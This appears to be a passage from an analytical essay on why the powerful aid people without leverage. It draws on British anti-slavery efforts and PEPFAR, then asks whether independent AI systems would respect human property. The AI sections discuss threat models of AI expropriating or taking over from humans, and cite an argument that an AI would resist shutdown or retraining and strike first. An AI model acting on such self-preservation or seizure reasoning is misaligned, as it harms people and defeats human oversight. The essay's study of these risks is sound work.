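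Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and spent the next sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trades. The people it was trying to help couldn't vote in British elections, and by the 1840s most of them were being taken to plantations in Brazil and Cuba, where a slave revolt would have done Britain little harm. The Royal Navy's efforts to stop the slave ships therefore can't be explained by British dependence on the people aboard.

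In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Kaufmann and Pape call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Yearly average, percent of national income |
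| --- | --- |
| Navy, diplomacy and legal costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Lost sugar shipping | 0.23 |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 |

These entries add up to 1.95 percent, so the published total seems to leave out one of them, probably the exports to West Africa. More importantly, the government bore only the first three, or 0.22 percent of national income. The rest is mainly business that Britain would supposedly have had if it had kept buying, selling and using slaves. Such estimates are uncertain because a merchant who gives up one trade can usually put some of his money into another. Relative to national income, the campaign cost the government about as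 much as rich countries spent on untied development aid, which recipients can spend without buying from the donor and which averaged 0.23 percent from 1975 to 1996.

In 1833 Parliament voted to free more than 800,000 enslaved people in British colonies and to pay their owners £20 million, about 5 percent of GDP. Officials expected this to require a 4 percent rise in all taxes for ten years. The freed people received nothing and had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) defends the payment as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. If so, the owners received the money because they had the leverage to block the law.

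### Why religious voters cared

In the mid-eighteenth century, most Britons already thought slavery immoral but did nothing about it. Kaufmann and Pape credit Dissenters with changing this. Dissenters were Protestants, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the Church of England, and the law barred them from universities and many public offices. They saw the Church, the aristocracy and the West Indian planters as parts of one corrupt system, and planters confirmed this view by persecuting Dissenting missionaries. Many Dissenters also believed that God punished whole nations for their sins, and took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as evidence.

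People who helped enslaved Africans because they feared God's anger were partly protecting themselves, so their motive wasn't the same as care. But this fear gave enslaved Africans no leverage of their own, because they couldn't bring about God's punishment. They benefited from an ideology whose followers acted as if the victims had a very powerful ally.

Kaufmann and Pape call the political deals that followed "saintly logrolls". In an ordinary logroll, two groups trade votes on each other's favourite issues. The abolitionists wouldn't compromise on slavery and agreed on little else, so they had nothing to trade. A party that helped them could gain only by keeping their votes or improving its reputation.

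In 1807 reputation mattered more, since few Dissenters could vote. Abolitionists had collected about 390,000 signatures in 1791 and 1792, a number equal to almost a fifth of all adult men. Conservatives were resisting other popular demands, above all for more people to have the vote, and they could concede abolition without threatening their power. This fits the legitimacy explanation well.

After the franchise widened in 1832, votes mattered more. Dissenters then made up about 21 percent of the electorate, and the gap between the two main parties ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points in the elections from 1835 to 1857. A tenth of Dissenters switching sides would have erased a 4-point lead, while erasing a 16-point lead would have taken almost two fifths of them. Politicians could see that opposing the campaign was riskier than paying for it.

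In 1841 the Whig government proposed to end the extra duty on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. Cheaper sugar would have been popular, but abolitionists objected, 33 Whig MPs deserted, and the government fell. Parliament equalised the duties anyway in 1846, after the one large popular campaign against the abolitionists' position, though the British public was still willing to pay for the navy's patrols. Sugar production in Brazil and Cuba then rose steeply, and by the end of the decade slave traders were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the peak in the 1780s.

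In 1850 some MPs tried to withdraw Britain's naval patrols against the slave trade, which at their height used more than 14 percent of the fleet. According to Marginal Revolution, Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied the votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the main reason MPs supported keeping them. By then, habit and national pride also helped maintain support. Over the whole campaign, the patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, a small number compared with the roughly 525,000 people traders shipped across the Atlantic in an average decade between 1811 and 1850. Britain had more success in 1850 when it sent warships into Brazilian harbours, after which Brazil began to enforce its own ban on the trade.

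### Was slavery still profitable?

Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) argues that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807 and that public pressure forced the government to act against the country's economic interests. Drescher was replying to Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), which argued that the West Indian sugar economy was in decline and that abolition suited British industry. According to a summary of Drescher's trade figures in The New York Review of Books, West Indian trade with England grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century, and its share of all British overseas trade began its long decline only well after abolition. Kaufmann and Pape's figures put the British colonies' share of world sugar production at 55 percent in 1805 and 15 percent by 1850.

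Ryden (2003), in *Does Decline Make Sense?*, reopened the economic case by pointing to overproduction and low sugar prices just before 1807. His account and Drescher's could both be accurate, because Drescher's figures measure trade, and planters can sell record amounts of sugar at prices that barely cover their costs. A glut would also have given owners of established plantations a reason to welcome a ban that kept new rivals from buying enslaved workers. But that is a weak reason for Parliament to make the ban permanent, and it doesn't explain why Britain spent decades chasing other countries' ships when success would raise the price of sugar for its own consumers.

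Economic interests affected who supported abolition. In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) studied about 12,000 petitions and found that industrial areas sent more of them, and that MPs with industrial interests were more likely to take the anti-slavery side in 1833. Only one MP with industrial interests had links to West Indian plantations, compared with 30 percent of merchants, 15 percent of the gentry and 7 percent of MPs with noble titles.

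The merchants were neutral on ending slavery and the nobles, if anything, leaned against it, although the nobles should have been more willing than the merchants if money alone had decided the matter. Figueroa and Fouka also analysed the MPs' speeches on all subjects and found that industrialists used more language about harm and fairness, and nobles less. Industrialists had little to gain or lose from abolition. Ideology probably has its greatest effect on people in that position, so there is reason to be cautious about expecting it to restrain those who profit from mistreatment.

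### What the revolts contributed

Enslaved people in British colonies had some power, unlike a profoundly disabled orphan. On 27 December 1831, a revolt later known as the Baptist War began in Jamaica, and troops and militia took several weeks to suppress it. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817–32*, calls the revolt the immediate cause of Parliament's vote to abolish slavery. In a summary of the research, Ward reports that the suppression killed around 500 of the island's roughly 300,000 enslaved people.

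In *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, Leon-Ablan (2024) tries to measure how revolts affected abolition. His theory is that revolts made slaves a worse investment, so owners living in Britain became more willing to give them up for compensation and pressed their MPs to support this. Consistent with this theory, slave prices in Jamaica fell after a large revolt. He then compared 192 English and Welsh boroughs and found that those with more residents who owned slaves in rebellious colonies were more likely to have an MP on the abolitionist side. He attributes 37 to 43 votes to the revolts.

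His draft is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. The margin of error for the higher estimate runs from about 5 to 80 votes. St Vincent had no large revolt in the period, yet owners with slaves there seem to have influenced their MPs at least as much as owners with slaves in Jamaica did. The St Vincent estimate, however, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The abolitionists also lost all seven votes he studied, which concerned the terms of abolition. According to Figueroa and Fouka, the anti-slavery position in such votes was to pay owners less. An owner hoping for compensation is unlikely to have wanted his MP to support that.

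The revolt could have mattered in a simpler way, through the planters' reaction to it. Their militias burned Methodist and Baptist churches and tried to court-martial two missionaries, which outraged Dissenters in Britain just as many of them were gaining the vote. In that case, the enslaved rebels had leverage through the Dissenters, although the planters' attacks created much of it.

Revolts could also set abolition back. Blackburn's *Gunboat Abolitionism* describes how the great slave revolt that began in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 frightened those in power and helped stop all reform in Britain for a time. By 1804 the former slaves had defeated Napoleon's army and founded Haiti, and Britain, again at war with France, found itself on their side.

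Because of the revolts, both leverage and ideology played a part in emancipation in 1833. The patrols off Africa are better evidence for ideology, because the captives on Brazilian and Cuban ships couldn't threaten any British interest.

### HIV treatment abroad

In January 2003 President George W. Bush proposed spending $15 billion over five years on HIV in poor countries. A few advisers had worked on the plan in near secrecy, and Congress approved it in May with large majorities from both parties. The programme, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), has since spent more than $100 billion. Its 2024 budget was about $6.5 billion, or roughly $20 per American and 0.02 percent of national income. As a share of national income, it cost the US government about a tenth of what the campaign against the slave trade had cost the British government.

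*US actions harm global efforts to prevent and treat HIV* (Ungar, 2026) gives the usual estimate that PEPFAR has saved at least 26 million lives. Such totals come from models of how many people would have died without the programme, so they depend on assumptions about what other donors and governments would have done instead. Bendavid and colleagues (2012) used a more direct method for the early years, comparing adult deaths in nine African countries where PEPFAR concentrated its money with deaths in 18 others. An adult's odds of dying fell by about 16 percent more in the first group, which implies around 740,000 fewer deaths between 2004 and 2008. Even if the 26 million figure is several times too high, PEPFAR has saved millions of people who could offer Americans very little.

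Many political scientists think governments give aid mainly to buy influence. Alberto Alesina and David Dollar (2000) found that former colonies and political allies received much more aid than other equally poor countries. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) used the rotating two-year seats on the United Nations Security Council as a natural experiment. American aid to a country rose by 59 percent while it held a seat and could trade its vote for aid, then fell back afterwards. The weaker claim in the dependence thesis predicts this pattern.

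PEPFAR fits this pattern less well. Most of its original 15 focus countries were African states with severe epidemics, including South Africa, whose government opposed the invasion of Iraq. The 15 also included Guyana and Haiti, two small, poor countries. Some officials argued that AIDS could destabilise governments and threaten American security, and a popular programme can improve a country's reputation. But the United States could have won foreign governments' favour for less money than it takes to give their poorest citizens daily medicine for life.

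Religious voters and their ideas were important here too. Evangelical Christians made up a large part of Bush's coalition, and many had come to see AIDS in Africa as a moral emergency. The original law reserved a third of prevention money for programmes promoting abstinence until marriage. The arrangement resembles a saintly logroll, except that Bush seems to have shared his supporters' beliefs. The abstinence requirement also meant that help came on the donors' moral terms, as it had when Dissenters set out to turn freed slaves into pious Protestants.

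### How quickly the help stopped

In January 2025 Theopista Masenge, a paediatrician, was introducing new treatments for children with HIV at a hospital in Mbeya, Tanzania, when a caller told her to stop work at once (Kent 2026, *The Trump administration said it would prioritize ending mother-to-child HIV transmission*). President Trump had ordered a pause in foreign aid on his first day back in office. Within weeks his administration allowed some HIV treatment to resume, but also cancelled thousands of grants and dismantled the agency that managed much of the work.

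The best count of the damage so far is in *Taking the Pulse of PEPFAR* (2026), a survey by the research charity amfAR. Ungar reports that 166 organisations in 46 countries replied, nearly a quarter of those contacted. They closed more than 1,700 clinics, drop-in centres and other sites and lost more than 16,000 full-time staff because grants were cancelled. The government had told providers to continue testing, treating patients and preventing mother-to-child transmission, but most of the organisations reported disruption to those services too.

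The organisations that didn't reply may have suffered more or less than those that did. Groups that had collapsed would have struggled to answer, while groups with secure funding may have had less reason to. The survey also counts buildings and jobs but not deaths. Some patients will have found another clinic, and others will have stopped treatment without anyone recording what happened to them.

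Projections are much more alarming. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, estimated in 2025 that a permanent end to American support could cause about 4 million additional deaths by 2029. American support hasn't fully ended, and much of the treatment has continued. But *Millions who rely on US-funded HIV/AIDS programs face uncertainty* (Kent, 2026) reported in July 2026 that another 120 grants would expire in September with no concrete system to replace them.

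The cuts affected some groups more than others. Most organisations that had served sex workers, drug users, transgender people or men who have sex with men permanently ended at least one service for them. Some did so to comply with American policy, even though they had lost no money. These groups had never had more or less leverage over Washington than other patients, so leverage can't explain the difference, but judgements about who deserved help can. Those judgements favoured infants in the official instructions, but that didn't keep Masenge's programme running.

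PEPFAR had lasted 22 years before its sudden disruption, through a severe recession and under presidents of both parties, including Trump in his first term. That is close to a generation, the standard set out earlier for lasting service, although the programme was too cheap to be a demanding test. Its disruption suggests that care among those in power can last a long time and still be fragile, because any one president can interrupt the work. If nine out of ten presidents would protect such a programme, the chance that ten in a row would do so is only about 35 percent.

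California's governor also wanted to stop helping the state's prisoners, but they could take him to court. The HIV patients had no comparable right to sue for next month's pills. In March 2025 the Supreme Court left in place an order to pay aid organisations about $2 billion, but this was a debt for work they had already done.

In July 2025 senators removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR from a package of spending cuts the president had requested, and many of those who objected to the cut were Republicans. So elite altruism survived among legislators, but they act slowly, and a clinic that can't pay its nurses may close before they vote.

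### How typical these cases are

Kaufmann and Pape chose to study the campaign against the slave trade because it was extraordinary, and they found no other clear example of a state giving up so much for an international moral cause. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against turning the campaign into a legend that makes later military interventions look easier than they are. Cases chosen because someone received help can prove that such help is possible, but they provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

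Britain also has a long record of failing to protect enslaved people. British ships carried more than three million Africans into slavery before 1807. For much of that time, Britons who learned about the trade were often horrified but did nothing. A historian of abolition discusses this gap between values and action in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*. Britain's treatment of enslaved people from 1807 onward provides a strong case for the influence of ideology, but if the record starts a century and a half earlier, profit usually prevailed.

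Institutions for people without families have a similar record, even leaving aside deliberate killing such as Aktion T4. In 2021, an Irish commission reported that about 9,000 children had died in 18 homes for unmarried mothers and their children between 1922 and 1998, 15 percent of the children who lived there. Officials knew about the high death rates at the time. Ireland was a democracy whose dominant religion taught that every life was sacred, but public opinion condemned the mothers, and hardly anyone with a vote wanted to be seen defending them.

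New York's Willowbrook State School, built for 4,000 people with intellectual disabilities, held about 6,000 in 1965. Researchers deliberately infected some of the children with hepatitis. The state paid for the residents' care throughout, and many had parents who visited and complained, but conditions remained terrible until a television reporter filmed inside in 1972. Parents then sued, and in 1975 the state agreed to reforms under court supervision.

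## Whether AI systems would treat people as workers treat pensioners

Retired people live among workers who could overpower them and take their savings but almost never do. Some writers expect AI to put everyone in a similar position. They have in mind what could be called independent AI, a system or population of systems whose output would not fall if people stopped cooperating with it. People would no longer do useful work, but they would still own land, houses and shares and could live on the income.

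### Retirement in a foreign country

*Prefer Law to Values* (2009), by the economist Robin Hanson, compares living among very capable robots to moving abroad. Someone who still works wants neighbours who value her skills, but a retiree mostly wants low prices, a few people she likes, and safety from theft and violence, and she doesn't need the locals to share her values. Hanson argues that people could live comfortably among such robots as retirees do abroad, so long as the robots kept the peace with people using the same law they used among themselves.

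Hanson doesn't explain there why the robots would keep applying that law to people. In *Retiring Humans*, he describes giving a talk to about 70 retired people, many of whom thought only empathy stopped others from killing them and taking their property. He replies that there are also economic reasons, but doesn't list them.

He had relied on a simpler reason in a 1996 email, *Re: Thinking about the future*, when he wrote that if an AI harmed people, "we would hunt it down and kill it", and perhaps its kin as well. People would lose that leverage once robots were stronger than the police, so the 2009 argument has to work without it.

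The comparison fits savings better than state pensions, because Hanson's retirees live on what they own rather than on a promise from current workers. The poorer half of the world's adults own about 2 percent of its wealth. Their main asset is their ability to work, which independent AI would make worthless. Even perfectly secure property rights would not help a disabled orphan who owns nothing, unless someone shared their property with her.

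### Trade, and what happens when it ends

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that, to protect people, capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages it. Under current law, an AI belongs to a company, which has reason to shut it down or retrain it if its goals differ from the company's. A capable AI would then have reason to resist, and each side would do best to strike first.

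Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with invented payoffs. If the two sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get less than if they had left each other alone.

Contracts and property give them the option of trading instead:

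| | People attack | People trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3 each, and another round |

After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack. If both sides expect to trade for long enough, neither has a reason to attack a peaceful partner.

This result depends more on patience than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They say that if the players value later gains less than earlier ones, trade will generally just need more rounds to become the better choice. But if an AI values each round's gains 0.1 percent less than the previous round's, even endless trade is worth only 3,000 to it, so it should attack. Endless trade and attack break even at a discount of 0.06 percent a round. If a round lasts a day, that limit is about 20 percent a year, and an AI could easily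 be more patient than that. If a round lasts a month, the limit is only about 0.7 percent a year.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade also can't keep the peace if both sides foresee when the trade will end. If both knew which round was the last, each would plan to attack in it, so each would do better to attack one round earlier, and so on back to the first round.

People and AI systems can keep trading only as long as people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they might always have something, even if AI becomes better at every task. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. But an AI that was short of energy would have no reason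 to pay them, because it could do the work with less energy than people need to live.

A comment on *AI Alignment Through Comparative Advantage* raises the further problem that the amount of work an AI can do isn't fixed. An AI might be able to use the land and power that keep people alive to make more copies of itself, whereas the lawyer can't add hours to her day by taking the accountant's food.

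Salib and Goldstein make an exception for AI systems that need nothing from people. Once people have nothing to offer, they write, these rights provide no safety, and an AI's best strategy is again to seize what people own. Selling land and minerals would only postpone this, since the trade ends once the AI has bought them all. They make the same exception for systems so powerful that people could neither threaten them nor offer them anything, and say of that case, "We are dead either way." In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib agrees that the model doesn't apply to an AI with nothing to fear from people.

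Their proposal therefore applies the dependence thesis. It could keep people safe as long as they have leverage, but it doesn't explain why an AI would support them in retirement.

### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, argues that people's property could be safe even if nobody wanted their labour. On his account, AI systems that own property need everyone to trust that ownership is secure, because otherwise others will stop working and investing. If some AI systems robbed people, the rest could expect the same to happen to them. They would therefore have a reason to defend people's property even if they didn't care about people, which would give people leverage through others.

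Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they don't partly because they feel affection for Alaskans, but mostly because doing so would damage everyone else's confidence. He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain. He told Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

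Filan objected that Alaskans are much like other Americans, and that property rights are useful because they encourage people to produce things. Russian peasants grew less because the state took what they grew (and there was also a civil war). Neither example is much evidence about the effects of taking property from people who produce nothing. AI systems could rob such people and still protect every producer's property, so no producer would have a reason to work less.

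### Why the young spare the old

Critics in online debates have made the objection by analogy with retirement. Young workers could vote to kill the retired and share out their savings. The critics say they don't because they expect to be old, love their parents, and would find it hard to organise the overthrow of people with so much accumulated power. AI systems would not grow old or have elderly parents, so only the difficulty of organising would remain, and the critics doubt it would hold back systems much cleverer than people for long.

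The defenders answer that if a coalition of AI systems takes people's property because it can, a stronger coalition can later do the same to its members. Groups often leave weaker groups alone even when they could gain by robbing them. The Amish, for example, keep their farms, though they are an imperfect comparison because, unlike pensioners, they still work.

This answer works if the first robbery sets a precedent that the strong may take from the weak, but not if the precedent is only that AI systems may take from humans, because then no AI would have reason to fear being robbed next.

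Family ties carry over to AI even less well. Relatives who protested against the Nazi killings of disabled patients did so because they loved the victims. An AI could have a similar attachment to people if its makers gave it one, and Assadi thinks some current models already have it. But such an AI would protect people because it cared about them, so Hanson's economic reasons would be unnecessary.

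### Does robbing one group frighten the others?

Past societies have often denied property rights to particular groups, usually without making anyone else's property less secure. American colonies and states governed enslaved people under slave codes, a separate and very unequal body of law (Fortune 2015). In 1662 Virginia decided that a child's status followed the mother's, so white families could be fairly sure that slavery would never reach them. They kept investing, and much of their investment was in slaves. But free Black people had reason to be afraid, because kidnappers sometimes sold them into slavery.

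Under English common law, a husband took over his wife's money and wages and controlled her land. Parliament didn't end most of this until 1870 and 1882, so Britain industrialised while the law still denied property to most married women. Men didn't conclude that their own property was in danger, because these rules applied only to wives. Rich fathers did worry about their daughters, and used trusts to keep family money away from sons-in-law.

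The law treats children more gently. They usually can't manage their own property, but a guardian has to preserve it for them until they grow up. Everyone who makes such laws was once a child, and many have children. The retirement argument relies on roughly this kind of treatment, but children receive it because of family ties and shared experience, which AI systems would lack.

Most of these groups never had full property rights. People would start with theirs, and taking rights away might cause more alarm than never granting them. But in the closest American example, in 1942, the government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, to leave their homes on the West Coast. Many lost farms and shops. Other Americans kept investing, probably because the victims were a small and clearly defined group and nobody else expected the same treatment.

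Robbing a minority can damage trade more widely, as Salib and Goldstein's example of the Portuguese Inquisition suggests. Inquisitors seized the assets of wealthy merchants whom they accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general, because they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison and couldn't easily tell whom the Inquisition would accuse next. People living on rents and dividends might owe AI systems very little, and nobody would mistake an AI for one of them, so robbing them might not disrupt trade among AI systems in the same way.

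Assadi uses the removal of the Cherokees in the 1830s to argue that expropriation harms those who carry it out. The United States broke its agreements with the Cherokees, and he thinks this gave other tribes good reason to distrust its offers, which made later wars worse. If he is right, other Native Americans came to fear expropriation, but white settlers had no reason to, and many of them got the land.

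In all these cases, fear spread to people who had lent the victims money or who might share whatever had made them targets. A comment on *Retiring Humans* points out that robots could organise around the very clear distinction between themselves and people. Assadi replies that most clear distinctions between groups never lead to war, and that coalitions might include both people and AI systems. He thinks denying AI systems rights is the surest way to make the distinction matter, since slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people. That may be a good reason to grant AI systems rights, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to respect people's property long after they have secured those rights.

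AI systems might be able to take people's homes without breaking the law they shared with them. Suppose a government taxed all land at a rate that a data centre could afford. The tax would apply equally to everyone and give AI systems no cause for alarm, but most people would lose their homes unless they owned shares that grew with the economy. Salib and Goldstein observe that governments rarely tax foreign companies into ruin, even though those companies can't vote, because governments would lose the benefits of doing business with them. That incentive wouldn't protect people who had stopped producing anything.

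Peace also doesn't guarantee that people keep what they have. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each expects 40 percent from fighting, so they can bargain over the remaining 20. If the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent, it would expect about 98 percent from fighting, and people could keep at most about 2 percent. Assadi accepts that partial expropriation can benefit the stronger side. He told Filan that Thomas Jefferson's policy of pressing tribes to give up most of their land in return for tools and training was economically rational, though he didn't call it just.

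### Old age for machines

An AI doesn't tire, but a newer one can make it obsolete. Salib mentioned to Filan that OpenAI was putting its old model GPT-4 on a hard drive for future historians. This resembles retirement, except that GPT-4 had no savings to lose.

Assadi thinks obsolescence would give AI systems an insurance motive. He imagines weak, medium and strong AI systems that all work and save. The weak ones know that they will be useless one day, so they would oppose any rule that lets the useful take from the useless, including one that lets the strong systems rob people.

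AI systems would then be like the middle-aged voters who keep pensions going, but only if several conditions hold, and none of them is certain to.

AI systems would treat people as workers treat pensioners only if they expected to outlive their own usefulness. Filan suggested that designers could make AI systems easy to upgrade, in which case the systems might never become obsolete. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. Perhaps they could, but the brain didn't evolve to be upgraded, so people would probably be harder to upgrade.

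An AI would also have to care what happened to its property after it became obsolete. One that wants to find prime numbers, for example, would want its savings to keep paying for the search. But if its successor wants the same thing, it can hand the savings over, so obsolescence is a threat only if the successor would spend them on something else.

Finally, later systems would have to follow its example. The strongest systems have the most power to rob people and are probably the furthest from obsolescence. The motive also weakens if AI systems expect a final generation that nothing will surpass. That generation would have nothing to fear, so the one before it would gain nothing by setting a good example. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier generation, as in a trading game with a known last round. Assadi replied that changing tastes could make even the best systems obsolete. The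 motive might also survive if systems don't know which generation is the last.

If these conditions hold, even a slight fear of losing their own property later could be enough to stop AI systems from robbing people. Suppose people own 1 percent of everything and AI systems own the other 99. Robbing people would gain the AI systems only that 1 percent, so it wouldn't be worth it if it raised their chance of later losing everything by more than one percentage point. Assadi expects AI systems to end up with most of the world's property, and this calculation is probably the strongest point in his favour. The argument fails only if the robbery adds almost nothing to their risk, which is what the history of clearly marked groups suggests.

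Assadi and Filan also discussed what would happen if the strongest systems, which could never become obsolete, did 60 percent of the work and weaker ones did 40. The weaker ones might strike if they saw people robbed. Filan suggested that the strong systems could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, and Assadi replied that the weaker ones might wreck the computers first. But it would be easier for the strong systems to promise that only humans would be robbed, and the weaker ones would then have to decide whether to believe them.

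Filan's best evidence against the idea is that people kill pigs. They could have spared weaker animals in the hope that stronger AI systems would one day spare them, but they haven't. Assadi answered that pigs don't follow a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about being overtaken by AI. Filan's impression is that even most people who work on AI risk eat meat. This is weak evidence, because they may doubt that an AI would care whether they ate meat, but it suggests that a remote worry about setting a precedent has little effect on daily habits.

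Assadi expects AI systems to keep finding it difficult to organise, because those with different goals would still have reasons to hide their strength and to doubt each other's promises. Salib and Goldstein are more worried about copies, and write that giving a system rights might no longer make people safer if it could easily coordinate with a huge number of copies of itself. A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* similarly objects that the law would have to stop anyone from centralising power.

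Assadi accepts that property rights would be little help against a single system that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy. He guesses that the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement is roughly 5 to 10 percent if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

### If a few people control the machines

AI may instead remain a tool that does what its owners want. A small group of politicians, executives or investors would then be the ones who no longer needed most people. Unlike an AI, they would grow old, have parents and children, and know people outside the group.

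Insiders would have little reason to support public pensions for their own old age, since their machines could look after them. They would have more reason to fear losing their position. An insider with a 5 percent chance of expulsion each year has a 40 percent chance of being expelled within ten years, so he should want outsiders to keep their homes and legal rights. But a rule that protected only former insiders would serve him almost as well. The US Congress drew a similar distinction when it restricted lawsuits by prisoners but not by other people. A ruler who was sure of keeping power wouldn't need even the rule protecting former insiders.

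Family ties would still matter, but they would cover few people. If a thousand people were in charge and each cared about 150 relatives and friends, they would have a personal reason to protect at most 150,000 people, about one in 53,000 of the world's population. General laws can extend such protection to strangers, as the Americans with Disabilities Act did, but machines that could identify everyone at almost no cost would make it easier to help only the people on a list.

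Legitimacy would weaken the most as a restraint on rulers, because machines could replace the soldiers, officials and taxpayers whose obedience rulers now need. It would still restrain rulers for as long as they needed human engineers and guards, and longer if developers had built the machines to refuse unlawful orders.

Norms, ideology and altruism can lead people to help those they don't need. The people in charge would have grown up with much the same beliefs about orphans and the old as everyone else, and some would have disabled children. But Nazi Germany abandoned the norm against killing disabled people within a few years of a change of government, and a small group has fewer members to convert than an electorate. If its members changed their minds, nobody outside could vote them out or make them obey a court. Most people would then depend on the beliefs of those in power as completely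 as disabled orphans do now.

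## How much an AI that needs no one would have to care about people

If people had nothing an independent AI wanted and no way to hurt it, it would give them something only if it cared about them. How much it would have to care depends on what it gives up by leaving resources to people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works this out in a model of bargaining between the world's people and its AI systems.

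People and the AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x, and the AI uses the rest for its own goal. Its capability, κ (kappa), is how much of that goal it could achieve with all the resources. Its independence, θ (theta), is the fraction of its output it would keep if people stopped working for it.

People's payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s is how much they can do with a given amount. The payoff rises with their share, but each increase adds less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632, which Mohseni calls b_H. AI raises s, so people can reach that payoff with a smaller share, and the smallest share that suffices is x_h. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, x_h is 0.1.

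The AI's payoff is (1 − α) times its goal output plus α times people's payoff. The weight α (alpha), which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the AI cares about people. Care here refers only to what the AI reliably does, whether or not it feels anything.

### What need and fear can buy

An AI with no care for people, a capability of 100 and an independence of 0.7 would produce 70 without people's help. With their help it would produce 100 minus whatever it handed over, so it would give them at most 30 percent of the resources. People need only 10 percent to be as well off as before, so both sides can gain from a deal. At an independence of 0.95, the AI would give them at most 5 percent, which isn't enough. At an independence of 1, it would give them nothing, because people add nothing to what it produces and any resources they keep are resources it can't use. Raising its capability to 1,000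 wouldn't change these limits, because output with and without people's help would rise by the same factor.

Even while the AI needs people, they may not get a good deal. An AI in a strong bargaining position would pay just enough to keep people working and to stop them from walking away. If a breakdown would cost people land or energy, they might accept less than they had before AI existed. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. Some division of resources would have benefited both sides in 62 percent of them, but an AI without care agreed to one in only 37 percent. (These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.)

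Who supplies the AI also matters. If several identical groups can provide what the AI needs, they underbid one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Rulers in selectorate theory can give their supporters less for much the same reason. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 percent of the population controls the AI's computing supply. The elite needs no care from the AI until the AI is 92 percent independent. Everyone else already needs care of 0.81 when the AI is half independent. This is because Mohseni assumes that they bargain from a weaker position and would lose more in a breakdown.

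People might also be able to damage a fully independent AI, in which case it would leave them a share of resources up to the fraction of its output that they could destroy. If they could destroy 5 units, that would be half of its output when κ is 10, but only 0.5 percent when κ is 1,000. A fixed threat therefore protects people less as the AI grows. Fear of rebels led a ruler in Oman to build schools, but his strength relative to the rebels was not growing a thousandfold.

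Mohseni assumes that AI systems will become more independent and harder to hurt as they become more capable. The model doesn't show that this will happen. New kinds of work for people might keep appearing, and then θ would never reach 1.

### The minimum amount of care

At θ = 1, only care is left. By leaving people the share x_h, the AI gives up κx_h of its own goal output and raises people's payoff from nothing to 0.632. It prefers this to leaving them nothing only if α × 0.632 is at least (1 − α) × κx_h. Rearranging gives a lower limit on the care people would need from it:

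α* ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

| Capability, κ | Share people need, x_h | Minimum care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.994 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.61 |

In the third row, the AI has to value a unit of people's payoff about 158 times as highly as a unit of its own output. In the fourth row, the resources needed to keep people have fallen at the same rate as the AI's capability has risen. If x_h shrinks in proportion to 1/κ, the product κx_h stays at 1, so the limit stays at 0.61 however capable the AI becomes.

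This is only a lower limit. At κ = 10, an AI with care of 0.65 would rather leave people a tenth of the resources than nothing, but it would most prefer to leave them about 6 percent. That would give them a payoff of 0.46, well below what they had before AI. The AI stops early because each additional unit of resources helps people less than the one before. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it needs care of 0.73 at κ = 10 and 0.996 at κ = 1,000.

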